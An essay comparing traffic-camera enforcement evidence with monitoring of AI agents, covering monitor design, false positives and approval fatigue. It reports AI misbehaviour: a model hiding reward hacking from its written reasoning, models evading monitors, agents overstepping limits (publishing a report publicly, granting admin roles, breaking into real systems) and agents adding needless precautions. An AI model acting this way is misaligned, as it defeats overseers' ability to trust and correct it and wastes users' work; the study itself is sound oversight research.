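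Researchers seldom measure diversion in studies of speed. Only one of the studies whose methods Amancio and colleagues tabulate lists traffic volume among its measures. In West London, casualties fell across the network, which suggests that diversion did not cancel the benefit there.

Cameras and road sensors on London's Tower Bridge detect overweight vehicles. The number crossing fell from six an hour to six a day, according to figures from a company that supplies such systems. The fall could mean that hauliers started loading their lorries properly, or that they sent them over another bridge. Either change would protect Tower Bridge, but rerouting would not protect London's bridges as a whole.

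Covered, unreadable or false number plates are a different kind of displacement. The driver still speeds past the same camera on the same road, but the authority can't link the violation to the right owner. Suppose a camera photographs 1,000 speeding cars a year and the share with unreadable plates rises from 5% to 15%. Usable cases fall from 950 to 850, about 11%, although just as many drivers are speeding. An authority can detect this by counting the pictures it rejects as well as the notices it sends. New York, where more drivers are covering their plates, would need both counts.

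A higher fine doesn't deter these drivers, since they don't expect to receive it. Average-speed cameras don't solve the problem either, and may be easier to evade, because they have to read the same plate twice. If each camera reads 95% of plates and their failures are unrelated, the pair can time only about 90% of cars.

### Average-speed cameras

Average-speed cameras remove most of the benefit of braking for a camera. For example, a driver on a 6 km road with a 60 km/h limit might drive at 60 km/h for the 0.5 km near a fixed camera and at 90 km/h elsewhere. The fixed camera would record no violation. But the slow stretch takes 30 seconds and the rest takes 220, so average-speed cameras at each end of the road would record an average of 86 km/h.

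A driver who did 90 km/h for the first 5.5 km would have to spend 140 seconds on the last 0.5 km, at about 13 km/h, to avoid being caught by an average-speed system, so it would be easier to drive at 60 km/h all the way.

Average-speed cameras also have better crash results. The table combines Høye's meta-analysis, figures from *How effective are speed cameras and average speed checks?* by SWOV, the Dutch road safety institute, and British studies that the Road Safety Observatory summarises.

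| Evidence | Crashes counted | Fall with fixed cameras | Fall with average-speed cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| Høye | All | About 20% | 30% |
| SWOV | Serious and fatal | 21% | 56% |
| British studies | All with injuries | 14% | 16% |
| British studies | Serious and fatal | 22% | 36.4% |

The advantage of average-speed cameras is much larger for severe crashes than for others. One would expect this if the cameras mainly prevent long stretches of very fast driving, since deaths and serious injuries rise more steeply with speed than other injuries do.

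The same percentage reduction also prevents more crashes when it applies to a longer road. On a 6 km road with two crashes per kilometre a year, a fixed camera that cuts crashes by 20% along 1 km prevents 0.4 crashes a year. An average-speed system that cuts them by 30% along the whole 6 km prevents 3.6. The real gap is probably smaller, because authorities put fixed cameras where crashes are most frequent.

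There is also less evidence for average-speed cameras. Høye had only five estimates from four studies, and SWOV's 56% appears to come from the same analysis. The British estimate is a good deal lower, and it is more trustworthy because it allows for regression to the mean. All these comparisons are between different groups of roads, so some of the difference may be due to the roads.

Average-speed cameras can miss speeding too. On the same 6 km road, a driver could do 120 km/h for 1 km and about 54 km/h for the other 5, take slightly over 360 seconds, and so average just under the 60 km/h limit. A fixed camera on the fast kilometre would have caught the car at twice the limit. Drivers may also learn how much tolerance the system allows. Montella and colleagues found that speeds on an Italian road with average-speed cameras fell sharply at first and then gradually rose again, which they attributed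 to this kind of learning.

### Single actions and whole trajectories

A monitor that checks an AI agent's actions one at a time has the same weakness as a fixed camera. Suppose a user asks an agent to free up disk space. The agent finds two copies of a dataset on different servers and deletes the first, which is acceptable because the second exists. Several hours later, it mistakes the second copy for a leftover and deletes that too. A monitor that checks each deletion separately may approve both, while one that reads the whole trajectory can detect that the agent has destroyed the data.

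OpenAI added a monitor that follows the whole trajectory after finding this kind of weakness in its own controls. The comparison with average-speed cameras is imperfect because a trajectory monitor relies on judgment rather than measurement. It may also miss one serious act in a long, otherwise ordinary record, much as an average can hide a burst of speed. Whole-trajectory review should therefore supplement checks on single actions, especially actions that are hard to undo.

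Monitoring a longer stretch delays detection. A fixed camera can detect a speeding car immediately, but in the 6 km example an average-speed system can't identify the violation until the car reaches the second camera, 250 seconds after the first. Similarly, if a monitor reads an agent's 1,000-step run only at the end, a violation at step 100 goes unnoticed for at least 900 more steps.

Reading the trajectory at intervals shortens the delay but increases the work, because each review has to cover everything so far. Here is the tradeoff for a run of 1,000 steps.

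| When the monitor reviews the run | Longest wait for a review | Steps the monitor reads in total |
|---|---|---|
| Once, at the end | 1,000 steps | 1,000 |
| Every 100 steps | 100 steps | 5,500 |
| Every 10 steps | 10 steps | 50,500 |
| After every step | 1 step | 500,500 |

The agent may also have to wait. If each review takes five seconds, reviewing after every step adds 83 minutes to the run, while reviewing every 100 steps adds less than one. A developer can reduce how much the monitor reads by giving it a summary of earlier steps, but the summary then has to include the detail that later turns out to matter, such as the first deletion in the disk-space example.

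### A penalty that moved shortcuts out of sight

Violations can also move between channels. During training, a model may find a shortcut that earns a high score without doing the task as intended, such as code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem. Developers call this reward hacking and may penalise it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which such a penalty accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

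Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning would have thought the penalty was working.

In *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a series of LessWrong posts, Cheng (2026) quotes further details from Google's safety report. The 61% refers to how often hacking-related terms appeared. Over the same run, features of the model's solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. If shortcuts rose by the same amount, there would have been 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model did not mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned would have fallen only from about 89 to 80.

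This is displacement between channels because the shortcuts continued while the evidence of them moved out of the reasoning. The model could avoid the penalty either by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing less about them. Training favoured writing less, because undetected shortcuts still earned reward. A road authority would get a similar result if it fined drivers who admitted in a survey to speeding. Drivers would keep speeding but admit it less often, which would make the survey useless.

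The closest equivalent on the road is a covered number plate. It hides the driver's identity without making any stretch of road safer, whereas a driver who brakes for a camera at least slows down there.

Google analysed a small, existing run that was not part of any production model, so the percentages may not apply to its products. In a comparable run that hid the reasoning from the grader, the model mentioned hacking about equally often throughout. This comparison is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions, but weaker evidence about the 26% rise, since shortcuts can become more common in any training run that rewards them.

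Dragan and Popa give the run as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Developers can still use the reasoning to find violations and then fix the task or the grader, but they may lose that evidence if they penalise the reasoning itself.

Some models may be more prone than others to move to channels that are not watched. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and that nobody knew this when Google released it because the test did not yet exist. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, performs better than earlier models but is also better at avoiding monitoring, according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026).

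UK AISI lists four channels that a monitor can watch: the model's internal activity, its written reasoning, its actions, and its communication with other agents. The model in Google's run still left signs of its shortcuts in its solutions, so Google could count the ones its written reasoning didn't mention. Experts disagree about whether monitoring actions alone would be enough to prevent harm, and about whether developers will move to models that reason entirely in their internal state, which would leave no written reasoning to monitor.

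In *Loss of Oversight*, the full report behind that list, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues drew on 25 expert interviews and identified more than twenty ways oversight could get worse. Some of the loss could go unnoticed because developers don't routinely track many of the properties oversight relies on. Google noticed the change in its run because it measured shortcuts separately from what the model wrote about them. If it had counted only the shortcuts the model admitted to, it would have recorded an improvement.

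### Gaps in coverage

Drivers can speed on the many roads without cameras, but nearly all traffic from OpenAI's internal coding agents is monitored, so they have few unwatched places to work. Even a small gap in monitoring can still matter if violations are concentrated there.

Suppose a company's agents make ten million runs, of which 0.1% are unmonitored and 1,000 contain a violation. If violations are spread evenly, only one is in the unmonitored runs. Then suppose some employees move the work responsible for 100 of the violations to a local set-up that the monitor doesn't cover. Overall coverage hardly changes, but the monitor's count falls by about 10%, which looks like deterrence, while the unmonitored runs now contain about 101 violations instead of one.

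People are more likely than models to cause this kind of displacement, because they usually decide where an agent runs. They may have innocent reasons, such as a developer who needs a local set-up for unusual hardware, or an employee who uses an agent on a personal account because the company hasn't approved one that does the job. Others may move to unmonitored systems because the monitor keeps interrupting legitimate work. A stricter monitor could then reduce violations on the company's own system but increase undetected violations elsewhere.

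Banning unapproved tools is unlikely to solve this alone, since the company would still have to detect their use. Making the approved tools at least as convenient gives people less reason to use others. The company can also put checks where work from all tools comes together. If every software change has to go through one shared repository, a check there also covers changes from local and unapproved agents. Like the cameras on Tower Bridge, though, it covers only what passes that point. An agent on a personal account could still send out confidential files without going through the repository.

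Somebody also has to update the list of approved tools and permissions as new agents appear. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab’s own code* discusses an analysis that looked for the people responsible for such jobs at AI companies. The analysis found nobody named in the public record for several of them, including keeping access policy current and deciding when to pause or restrict a model. Someone inside each company may well be doing these jobs, but outsiders can't check.

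### Random inspection

Displacement on the road seems to fall when drivers don't know where the cameras are, and a company can create similar uncertainty by inspecting agent runs at random. Most runs would get the usual automated check. A random sample that neither the agent nor its user could predict would get a slower, more thorough review, if possible by a person or a model from another developer.

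If inspectors pick each run with probability *q*, the chance that they pick at least one of *k* runs containing a violation is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*

If a company inspects a random 2% of agent runs, it has a 2% chance of catching a violation that happens once, but a 64% chance of catching at least one of 50. Random inspection is therefore much better at finding repeated violations than rare ones. This is useful for AI agents because a fault in a model tends to recur across its copies, and inspecting a single run can reveal it. Random inspection offers little protection against a single disastrous action, which a company has to block in advance.

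A company should probably inspect some kinds of work more often than others. If it reviews 2% of all runs and local set-ups account for one run in a thousand, only one in a thousand of its inspections will be of a local run. Reviewing 20% of local runs instead would add few inspections and make local set-ups much less attractive to anyone who wanted to avoid review.

But inspectors can only choose from runs they know about. An agent on a personal account leaves no trajectory in the company's records, so even a random sample can't include it. To find such agents, the company needs records that don't come from the monitor, such as bills for AI services or the access logs of its file stores. It can compare these with the list of monitored runs and ask about any activity that doesn't match.

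## New risks created by the way people and agents comply

A substitute risk is a harm that arises from the way people or agents comply with enforcement. Unlike with displacement, the violation does become rarer, but what people do instead creates a different danger. For example, a driver who brakes hard to avoid running a red light obeys the law but may cause a crash.

Counting violations can't reveal a substitute risk, because the harm comes from people who comply. Evaluators have to measure that harm separately and then decide how much of it is worth accepting.

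### Why drivers brake hard at red-light cameras

Cities install red-light cameras mainly to prevent side-on crashes, in which a car running a red light collides with one crossing its path. But the cameras also give drivers a reason to stop suddenly, which can cause rear-end crashes.

Gallagher and Fisher (2020), in *Criminal Deterrence when There Are Offsetting Risks*, treat a yellow light as a choice between two risks. Driving on saves time but may lead to a ticket or a side-on crash. Stopping avoids both but may lead to a rear-end crash. A camera makes a ticket for running the light almost certain, whereas without one a driver gets a ticket only if a police officer sees the violation. Some drivers will therefore stop at a camera even where stopping is more dangerous.

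The choice is hardest in what engineers call the dilemma zone. A car travelling at 60 km/h covers 16.7 metres a second. If the driver takes a second to react and then brakes at a comfortable 3 metres per second squared, the car needs about 63 metres to stop. During a three-second yellow light, it covers only 50 metres. A driver who is 55 metres away when the light turns yellow can neither stop comfortably nor reach the junction before the red without accelerating.

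Some drivers will deliberately brake hard at a camera to avoid a fine. Others will misjudge a wet road, or brake on impulse because they have seen the camera sign. Even a driver who stops safely may surprise the driver behind.

The cameras reduce the violation they target. In one study cited in Gallagher and Fisher's 2017 working paper, red-light running at eight junctions fell by 67% in the eight months after cameras were installed. But most drivers who run a red light do so just after it changes, before the cross traffic has started to move, so preventing these violations prevents fewer crashes than the 67% might suggest.

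### Three verdicts on Houston

Houston installed cameras at 66 junctions in 2006 and 2007 and issued about 800,000 tickets of $75 each. The police and the mayor's office opposed a ban, but residents voted for one by 53% to 47% in November 2010, and the city switched the cameras off immediately. They came back on for about a month in 2011 because of a contract dispute.

Three groups have evaluated the programme. Gallagher and Fisher studied the removal of the cameras, using police records of crashes from 2003 to 2014. *Report on the Effects of Houston-area Red Light Monitoring Cameras*, by Loftis, Ksiazkiewicz and Stein at Rice University, examines their introduction. The Houston police counted crashes before and after the removal, and the National Coalition for Safer Roads, which supports cameras, publicised the figures in *Houston Police Find 117% Increase in Traffic Crashes at Intersections*.

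| Evaluation | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gallagher and Fisher | 32 camera junctions and 45 similar junctions without cameras, before and after the removal | After removal, side-on crashes rose 26%, other crashes fell 18% and the total barely changed |
| Loftis and colleagues | 50 camera junctions and a simulation of the same junctions without cameras | About 28% fewer crashes on approaches with a camera |
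| Houston police | Former camera junctions in 2006–2010 and in 2010–2014 | After removal, crashes rose from 4,147 to 8,984, and fatal crashes from 10 to 13 |

The police figures are the weakest evidence because they have no comparison group. *Crashes Are Up After Red Light Cameras Are Removed* reports that assistant police chief Tim Oettmeier said the figures did not account for increases in traffic, and that the police were not attributing the rise to anything specific. Gallagher and Fisher point out that crashes also rose by a similar amount towards the end of the period at camera junctions in Dallas, which had kept its cameras on.

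The Rice researchers allowed for weather, season and the general decline in crashes. But all 50 junctions in their data received at least one camera, so they had to simulate what would have happened without cameras. The simulation relied on each junction's past, and Houston seems to have chosen junctions that had an unusually bad year in 2003. Regression to the mean could therefore explain much of the later improvement. In San Antonio, which had no cameras, crashes at the 66 most dangerous junctions in 2003 fell by about half by 2010, much as they did at Houston's camera junctions. Stein, one of the Rice researchers, co-wrote a 2006 memo advising the police not to use the 2003 data to choose sites.

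Loftis and colleagues also found that, with a single camera, crashes fell only on the approach it monitored. A return to normal crash levels could also explain this, because the city had put cameras on the approaches with more crashes, where such a return would be largest. Their estimate that cameras prevented about 792 collisions is also very uncertain. The 95% interval is 1,061 to 1,913 crashes with cameras and 1,518 to 3,167 without them. They counted all collisions together, so they could not tell whether rear-end crashes had increased.

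Gallagher and Fisher had the best design of the three, because the date of the referendum did not depend on how many crashes each junction had recently had. Their results also show how the total can stay the same while the mix changes. The camera junctions in their sample averaged 5.0 side-on crashes and 11.2 other crashes a year. A 26% increase in side-on crashes adds 1.3 a year, and an 18% decrease in the others removes 2.0. They directly estimated that total crashes fell by 3% after the removal, which could easily have been due to chance. They found no evidence that the cameras had reduced injuries either.

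The researchers left out 34 of the 66 camera junctions, which were too unlike the junctions without cameras to compare. Those 34 averaged about ten side-on crashes a year, twice as many as the junctions they kept, so cameras may have done the most good there. The rise in side-on crashes is also fairly uncertain. It almost disappeared when the researchers used Dallas's camera junctions for comparison, although other crashes fell by 28% in that comparison.

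After the cameras were removed, total crashes changed by somewhere between a fall of about 20% and a rise of about 17%, according to the margin of error on the study's main estimate. If the cameras had been cutting crashes by 28%, switching them off should have raised crashes by about 39%. The study is therefore hard to reconcile with the Rice estimate, but it does not rule out a modest benefit.

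### Weighing one kind of crash against another

A camera that causes as many crashes as it prevents can still be worthwhile if the crashes it prevents are worse. The net benefit is

(crashes prevented × cost of each) − (crashes caused × cost of each)

Suppose a camera prevents 10 side-on crashes that would each have cost 100, and causes 15 rear-end crashes that each cost 40. It prevents 1,000 in crash costs and adds 600, a net gain of 400. If each rear-end crash instead costs 70, the camera adds 1,050, a net loss of 50. The total number of crashes rises by five in both cases, but the camera produces a net gain only if a rear-end crash costs less than about 67.

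The Federal Highway Administration's *Safety Evaluation of Red-Light Cameras* (2005) did this calculation for 132 sites in seven American cities and counties, after correcting for regression to the mean. Side-on crashes fell by 24.6% (379 crashes) and rear-end crashes rose by 14.9% (375 crashes), so the total hardly changed, as in Houston.

The cameras had a net benefit because the side-on crashes they prevented were more severe than the rear-end crashes they added. There were 55 fewer side-on crashes with definite injuries and 32 more rear-end ones. A side-on crash with injuries also cost more, at about $64,000 compared with $54,000 for a rear-end crash. Overall, the cameras reduced the cost of crashes by about $39,000 per site per year, or $50,000 counting only crashes with injuries.

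These savings do not include the cost of running the cameras. Houston paid almost $90,000 a year per camera, according to Gallagher and Fisher, which is more than the average saving even after adjusting for inflation. Fines may cover a city's bill, but only by moving money from drivers to the city. The Federal Highway Administration found that cameras worked best at busy junctions with a high ratio of side-on to rear-end crashes, so a city that chose its sites carefully could expect to do better than average.

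Drivers who stop also have to wait. Gallagher and Fisher estimated that waiting time and running costs together equalled 9% to 13% of the cost of crashes at Houston's camera junctions, so the cameras had to reduce crash costs by at least that much to be worthwhile. Their best estimate was that the cameras raised crash costs by 12%, but the range of uncertainty includes a 31% reduction, so they could not rule out that the programme was worthwhile.

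### Approving actions without reading them

Evaluating an AI monitor requires the same calculation, because the monitor prevents some harm but may also delay or stop legitimate work and change how people and agents behave.

Many coding agents ask their user to approve each risky action. Users can comply by clicking "approve" without reading the request, but then they haven't checked the action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of these requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless.

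Better evidence comes from an experiment in which a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated monitor, auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands, regardless of session length. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users would. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, because auto mode lets its agent work longer without interruption.

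Tiredness is only part of the explanation. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that users' review of agents' actions was a factor in 105 of the 290 reports it analysed. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the agent's request for approval was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners may also approve requests because they have a deadline.

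Asking people for approval less often does not necessarily make them more careful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day. The agent attempted 18 actions: 11 were necessary, and 7 went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages. One group was asked to approve each action. In a second group, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the user. A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action.

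| | Approve every action | Model refers some actions | Rules set in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests to the user | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent by the user | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |

People who had set rules saw far fewer approval requests than those who reviewed every action. But when a request was for something they had not asked the agent to do, they approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the other group. Writing the rules may have made them feel protected, but Yan did not test this. The comparison is imperfect because each person's rules determined which requests appeared, and Yan assigned some later participants directly to the third group.

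The first two groups show how the cost-weighted calculation works. Asking users to approve every action blocked about 0.4 more unrequested actions per person than relying on the model's referrals. But these users completed only 94.1% of the necessary actions, compared with 96.9%, which is about 0.3 fewer per person. If an unrequested action is weighted at 100 and a missed necessary one at 40, asking about every action gains 28, before counting the extra 22 seconds. If a missed necessary action is weighted at 150, it loses 5. These differences are small enough to be due to chance, so they illustrate the method but don't settle which design is best.

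People who stop approving every action may still supervise the agent in other ways. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites research showing that experienced Claude Code users turn on automatic approval more often but also interrupt the agent more often.

### Delayed and abandoned work

A monitor that blocks actions can also stop an agent from finishing a legitimate task. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a two-stage monitor. A fast filter checks each action that could do real damage, and a slower check reasons about only the actions the filter flags. Anthropic tested the design on 10,000 real actions by its employees and on 52 "overeager" ones, in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted.

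The fast filter alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of overeager ones. With the second stage, the monitor blocked 0.4% of harmless actions but missed 17% of overeager ones. If agents take 100,000 harmless actions and 10 overeager ones, adding the second stage avoids 8,100 mistaken blocks but lets about one more overeager action through. Using the filter alone is therefore better only if that action would do more harm than about 8,000 interruptions. Deleting a production database could do that much harm, but leaving a folder untidy would not.

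After a mistaken block, the agent usually tries another approach, so the block adds only one retry. But after three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code stops and asks the user, or ends the run if no user can answer. If the monitor mistakenly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, an agent would collect 20 mistaken blocks in about 5,000 harmless actions, so a very long unattended run could end even though the agent did nothing wrong. Three mistaken blocks in a row would be extremely unlikely if they were independent, but a monitor that misclassifies one approach to a task may well block every other reasonable approach too.

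A blocked agent may also switch to a more dangerous action, like a driver who avoids a ticket by braking in front of a lorry. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents look for another path when a user refuses permission, and participants in the study described agents that did more than expected. In one incident at Anthropic, Claude could not upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. The monitor blocked that attempt. The obstacle in this case was a technical failure, but a refusal could have the same effect.

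To reduce this risk, Anthropic returns a reason with each block and tells the agent to look for a safer path without trying to get around the limit.

Agents can also be too cautious. *ParanoiaEval* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 200 pairs of coding tasks that differed in a single fact, such as whether an automatic system already ran the project's tests. When the facts made extra precautions unnecessary, agents still took them in 11.2% to 58.7% of runs, depending on the model and the software it ran in. They added backups or repeated checks that were someone else's job. In a follow-up study with 20 developers, such behaviour lowered satisfaction by 1.27 points on a five-point scale.

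Luo and colleagues did not compare monitored agents with unmonitored ones, so they don't show that monitors cause excessive caution. But a developer who used a monitor's flags in training could easily encourage such caution, since the monitor is unlikely to flag an extra backup. To detect this, the developer would have to measure unnecessary work as well as violations, just as traffic researchers count rear-end crashes.

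A company that stores every full trajectory for review also creates a valuable target for thieves, because trajectories can contain passwords, private messages and unreleased code. A large archive of coding trajectories might contain much of a company's source code, and Anthropic grades a leak of a company's entire source code 10 out of 10 on its harm scale.

A company can lower this risk by collecting less and deleting records sooner. Anthropic's blocking monitor reads only the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic left out the agent's explanations so that they couldn't lead the monitor to a bad decision, and left out the results of the agent's actions to keep out hostile instructions. This also reduces how much sensitive text the monitor handles, but it sometimes leaves the monitor without enough context. For example, if an agent cancels a job that the user never named, the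 monitor can't tell whether the agent looked the job up or invented it.

### When everyone leaves safety to someone else

An agent might also take less care if it expects a monitor to catch its mistakes. This resembles what psychologists call diffusion of responsibility, in which someone who would have acted if alone does nothing because others are present.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in teams of AI agents. In one experiment, agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their goals were to catch at least 95% of cases and to keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could achieve both, so the agents had to choose how to balance safety against cost. In some runs, a single agent did the whole job, and in others, a project manager divided it among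 eight coding agents that all ran on the same model.

A model's behaviour on its own is a poor guide to how a team of its copies will behave. When a team of Claude Mythos Preview copies built a program to detect sepsis, the share of cases it caught was about 59 percentage points lower than when a single copy built it. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and about 1 point for Sonnet 4.6. In a second experiment, on recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points.

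To find out why, the researchers had another model read the transcripts. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole program, and so less likely to discover that it missed sick patients. When they discovered the problem, they were less likely to fix it. Across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher on safety than teams. After the researchers accounted for testing, discovery and repair, the gap shrank to 4 points, which suggests these behaviours explain most of the gap. The evidence was weaker in the news experiment, where these behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

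Adding reviewers did not reliably help, even when the researchers told them to look for safety problems in the whole system. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, one agent responsible for the whole system and able to change any part of it.

The reviewers are the closest thing in the study to a monitor that agents know about, because the coding agents could not finish a task until a reviewer approved it. But the reviewers belonged to the team, ran on the same model and judged finished work. An outside monitor that reads trajectories and can block actions might have a different effect. Srinivasan and colleagues also did not test whether a single agent becomes less careful when its instructions mention a monitor. *ParanoiaEval* found that agents often repeated checks they knew were someone else's job, which is some reason to doubt that mentioning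 a monitor would make them less careful.

A small loss of care by an agent could cancel a monitor's benefit. Suppose an agent working alone corrects 90 of its 100 mistakes, leaving 10. A monitor that catches 60% of the remaining mistakes reduces that to 4. But if the agent relies on the monitor and corrects only 70, the monitor catches 18 of the remaining 30 and misses 12, which is more than the 10 left with no monitor.

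A developer could test for this by giving agents the same tasks with and without a sentence about a monitor in the instructions, then counting the mistakes the agents leave before the monitor acts. Until someone runs that test, it seems sensible for developers who mention a monitor in the instructions to add that the agent remains responsible for the result.

### Redesigning the junction

*You don't have to put on the red-light cameras* (Morel, 2020) reports that Gallagher recommends relying less on red-light cameras and changing the junction itself, for example with a roundabout or a different traffic flow. A roundabout without signals has no red light to run, so drivers have no reason to brake to avoid a ticket. A longer yellow light is a smaller change of the same kind. In the earlier example, lengthening the yellow from three seconds to four would let the car cover 67 metres, more than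 the 63 it needs to stop, so the dilemma zone would disappear at that speed.

The equivalent for an AI agent is to narrow its permissions. In another incident at Anthropic, an employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, but Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the account. The monitor flagged the mismatch. If Claude's account had been unable to grant administrative roles, Claude could not have made this mistake, and nobody would have had to rely on the monitor to catch it.

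A company can also make mistakes easier to undo. Claude Code's auto mode lets the agent edit files inside a project without consulting the monitor, because the user can review the changes through version control, which keeps earlier versions of the files. This avoids the delay of consulting the monitor and some of the risk.

Users may remove limits on an agent's permissions if they find them too inconvenient. Anthropic describes sandboxes as safe but laborious, because someone has to configure each new capability and many tasks need network access. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written standing permissions for shell commands, and many of these were broad enough to let the agent run almost anything. Auto mode disregards the broadest ones.

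Ordinary users also seem reluctant to set firm limits. Yan's participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and "never" for only 16. A company's administrators are probably better placed to decide, for instance, that a report-writing agent should never be able to delete a database.

A monitor helps most with actions that are too useful to forbid but too dangerous to allow freely. For example, an agent that maintains software sometimes has to delete old branches (separate lines of work on the code), and no fixed permission can establish which ones the user wanted to keep. Gallagher similarly thinks cameras could still work well at junctions that have many side-on crashes year after year.

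## False positives when violations are rare

A false positive is a flag on an innocent case, such as a ticket for a driver who kept to the speed limit. The false positive rate is the share of innocent cases that a camera or monitor flags. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real violations, and it also depends on the base rate, which is the share of all cases that are real violations. When violations are rare enough, a monitor can have a very low false positive rate and still be wrong about nearly everything it flags.

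Suppose a company's agents produce 10 million trajectories, of which 100 contain a violation. A monitor catches 90% of the violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other trajectories. The number of flags is

0.9 × 100 + 0.001 × 9,999,900 ≈ 10,090

Only 90 of these flags mark actual violations, so precision is 0.9%, and staff have to read about 112 flagged trajectories for each violation they find.

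With a base rate *b*, a detection rate *d* and a false positive rate *f*, precision is

*bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

Catching all 100 violations would raise precision only to 1%. For half the flags to be correct, the monitor could flag only about one in 110,000 innocent trajectories. OpenAI's count of moderate alerts implies a false positive rate of at most 0.01% at that severity, but even that rate would give a precision of only 8% in this example.

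### Why speeding is an easier case

The same monitor would do well if violations were common. The table applies its error rates to 10 million cases with different base rates.

| Base rate | Real flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 900,000 | 9,000 | 99% |
| 1 in 50 | 180,000 | 9,800 | 95% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9,000 | 9,990 | 47% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90 | 10,000 | 0.9% |

Speeding belongs near the top of the table. Even while Toronto's cameras were running, about one vehicle in 50 was travelling at least 11 km/h over the limit. New York issued 5.7 million speed-camera notices in 2022, according to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Department of Transportation’s Speed Camera* (2024). A speed camera also has the advantage of measuring the violation directly.

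Precision tends to fall when enforcement reduces violations. The average fixed camera site in New York produced 123 notices a day in 2014 and fewer than 10 in 2022. If one notice a day had been wrong in both years, the share of wrong notices would have risen from under 1% to over 10%, even though the equipment was no worse. A monitor that deters violations by AI agents would have the same problem.

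### Checking the flags again

A company can remove many false flags by checking each flagged trajectory again. Suppose the second check keeps 90% of the real flags and 1% of the false ones, and its mistakes are unrelated to the monitor's. It leaves 81 real violations and about 100 false flags, so about 45% of the cases that reach a person are real violations. It also dismisses nine violations that the monitor had caught.

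Queensland's phone and seatbelt cameras work this way, and they look for offences much rarer than speeding. The Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025) gives the figures for 2024.

| Stage | Cases | Share that went further |
|---|---|---|
| Software assesses the pictures | 208.4 million | 1.3% |
| The contractor's staff check what the software flagged | 2.7 million | 5% |
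| Two people at the state revenue office check each remaining case | 137,000 | 83% |
| The office issues a fine | 114,000 | – |

About one in every 1,800 assessments led to a fine. If every fine was correct and every case that staff dropped involved no offence, the software had a false positive rate of 1.2% and a precision of 4%. Both figures are rough, because staff may drop a real offence when the picture is unclear, and the fines include some that the office later withdrew.

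The low precision was partly deliberate. The Queensland Audit Office explains that sending so many cases to the contractor's staff lets them check more of the software's assessments while its accuracy improves. The totals can't show how many offences the software missed among the 205.7 million assessments it screened out.

### When both checks make the same mistake

The two checks leave 81 real flags and 100 false ones only if they are independent, meaning that a mistake by one doesn't make a mistake by the other more likely. But many wrongly flagged trajectories look suspicious for a reason that would mislead another reader too. For example, an agent may delete a customer's records because the customer asked for this in an email that isn't part of the trajectory. Another model that reads the same trajectory won't see the email either.

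Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 false flags are cases like this, and the other check keeps half of them, along with 1% of the remaining 8,000. That leaves 1,080 false flags instead of 100, and precision is 7% instead of 45%. The problem is likely to be worse if both checks run on similar models, since copies of a model tend to fail on the same cases.

The monitor behind Claude Code's auto mode has a fast filter and a slower reasoning step. Both read the same input except for the final instruction, so the reasoning step has no new evidence. Anthropic chose this design partly because it takes little extra computation, as the model can reuse most of its earlier processing. The published error rates imply that the reasoning step keeps about 89% of the filter's correct flags and 5% of its false ones. In the worked example, a check with these rates would leave 80 correct flags and about 470 false ones.

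A person and a monitor may not fail independently. Anthropic reports that the 1,053 paid testers in its experiment rejected 137 (15%) of the 937 dangerous commands that auto mode blocked, but only 6 (5%) of the 116 that it allowed. If the failures had been unrelated, these percentages would have been about the same. Some commands were probably harder for both people and the monitor to recognise as dangerous.

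Checks are less likely to fail on the same cases if they use different evidence. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during hacking exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Anthropic tested several monitors on the records of three of the incidents. These monitors included auto mode, which doesn't read the agent's reasoning, and a monitor for later review, which does.

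| Model in the incident | Auto mode | Monitor that reads the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Would have blocked 66% of actions | Flagged about 1% of actions |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Would have blocked 55% of actions | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack |
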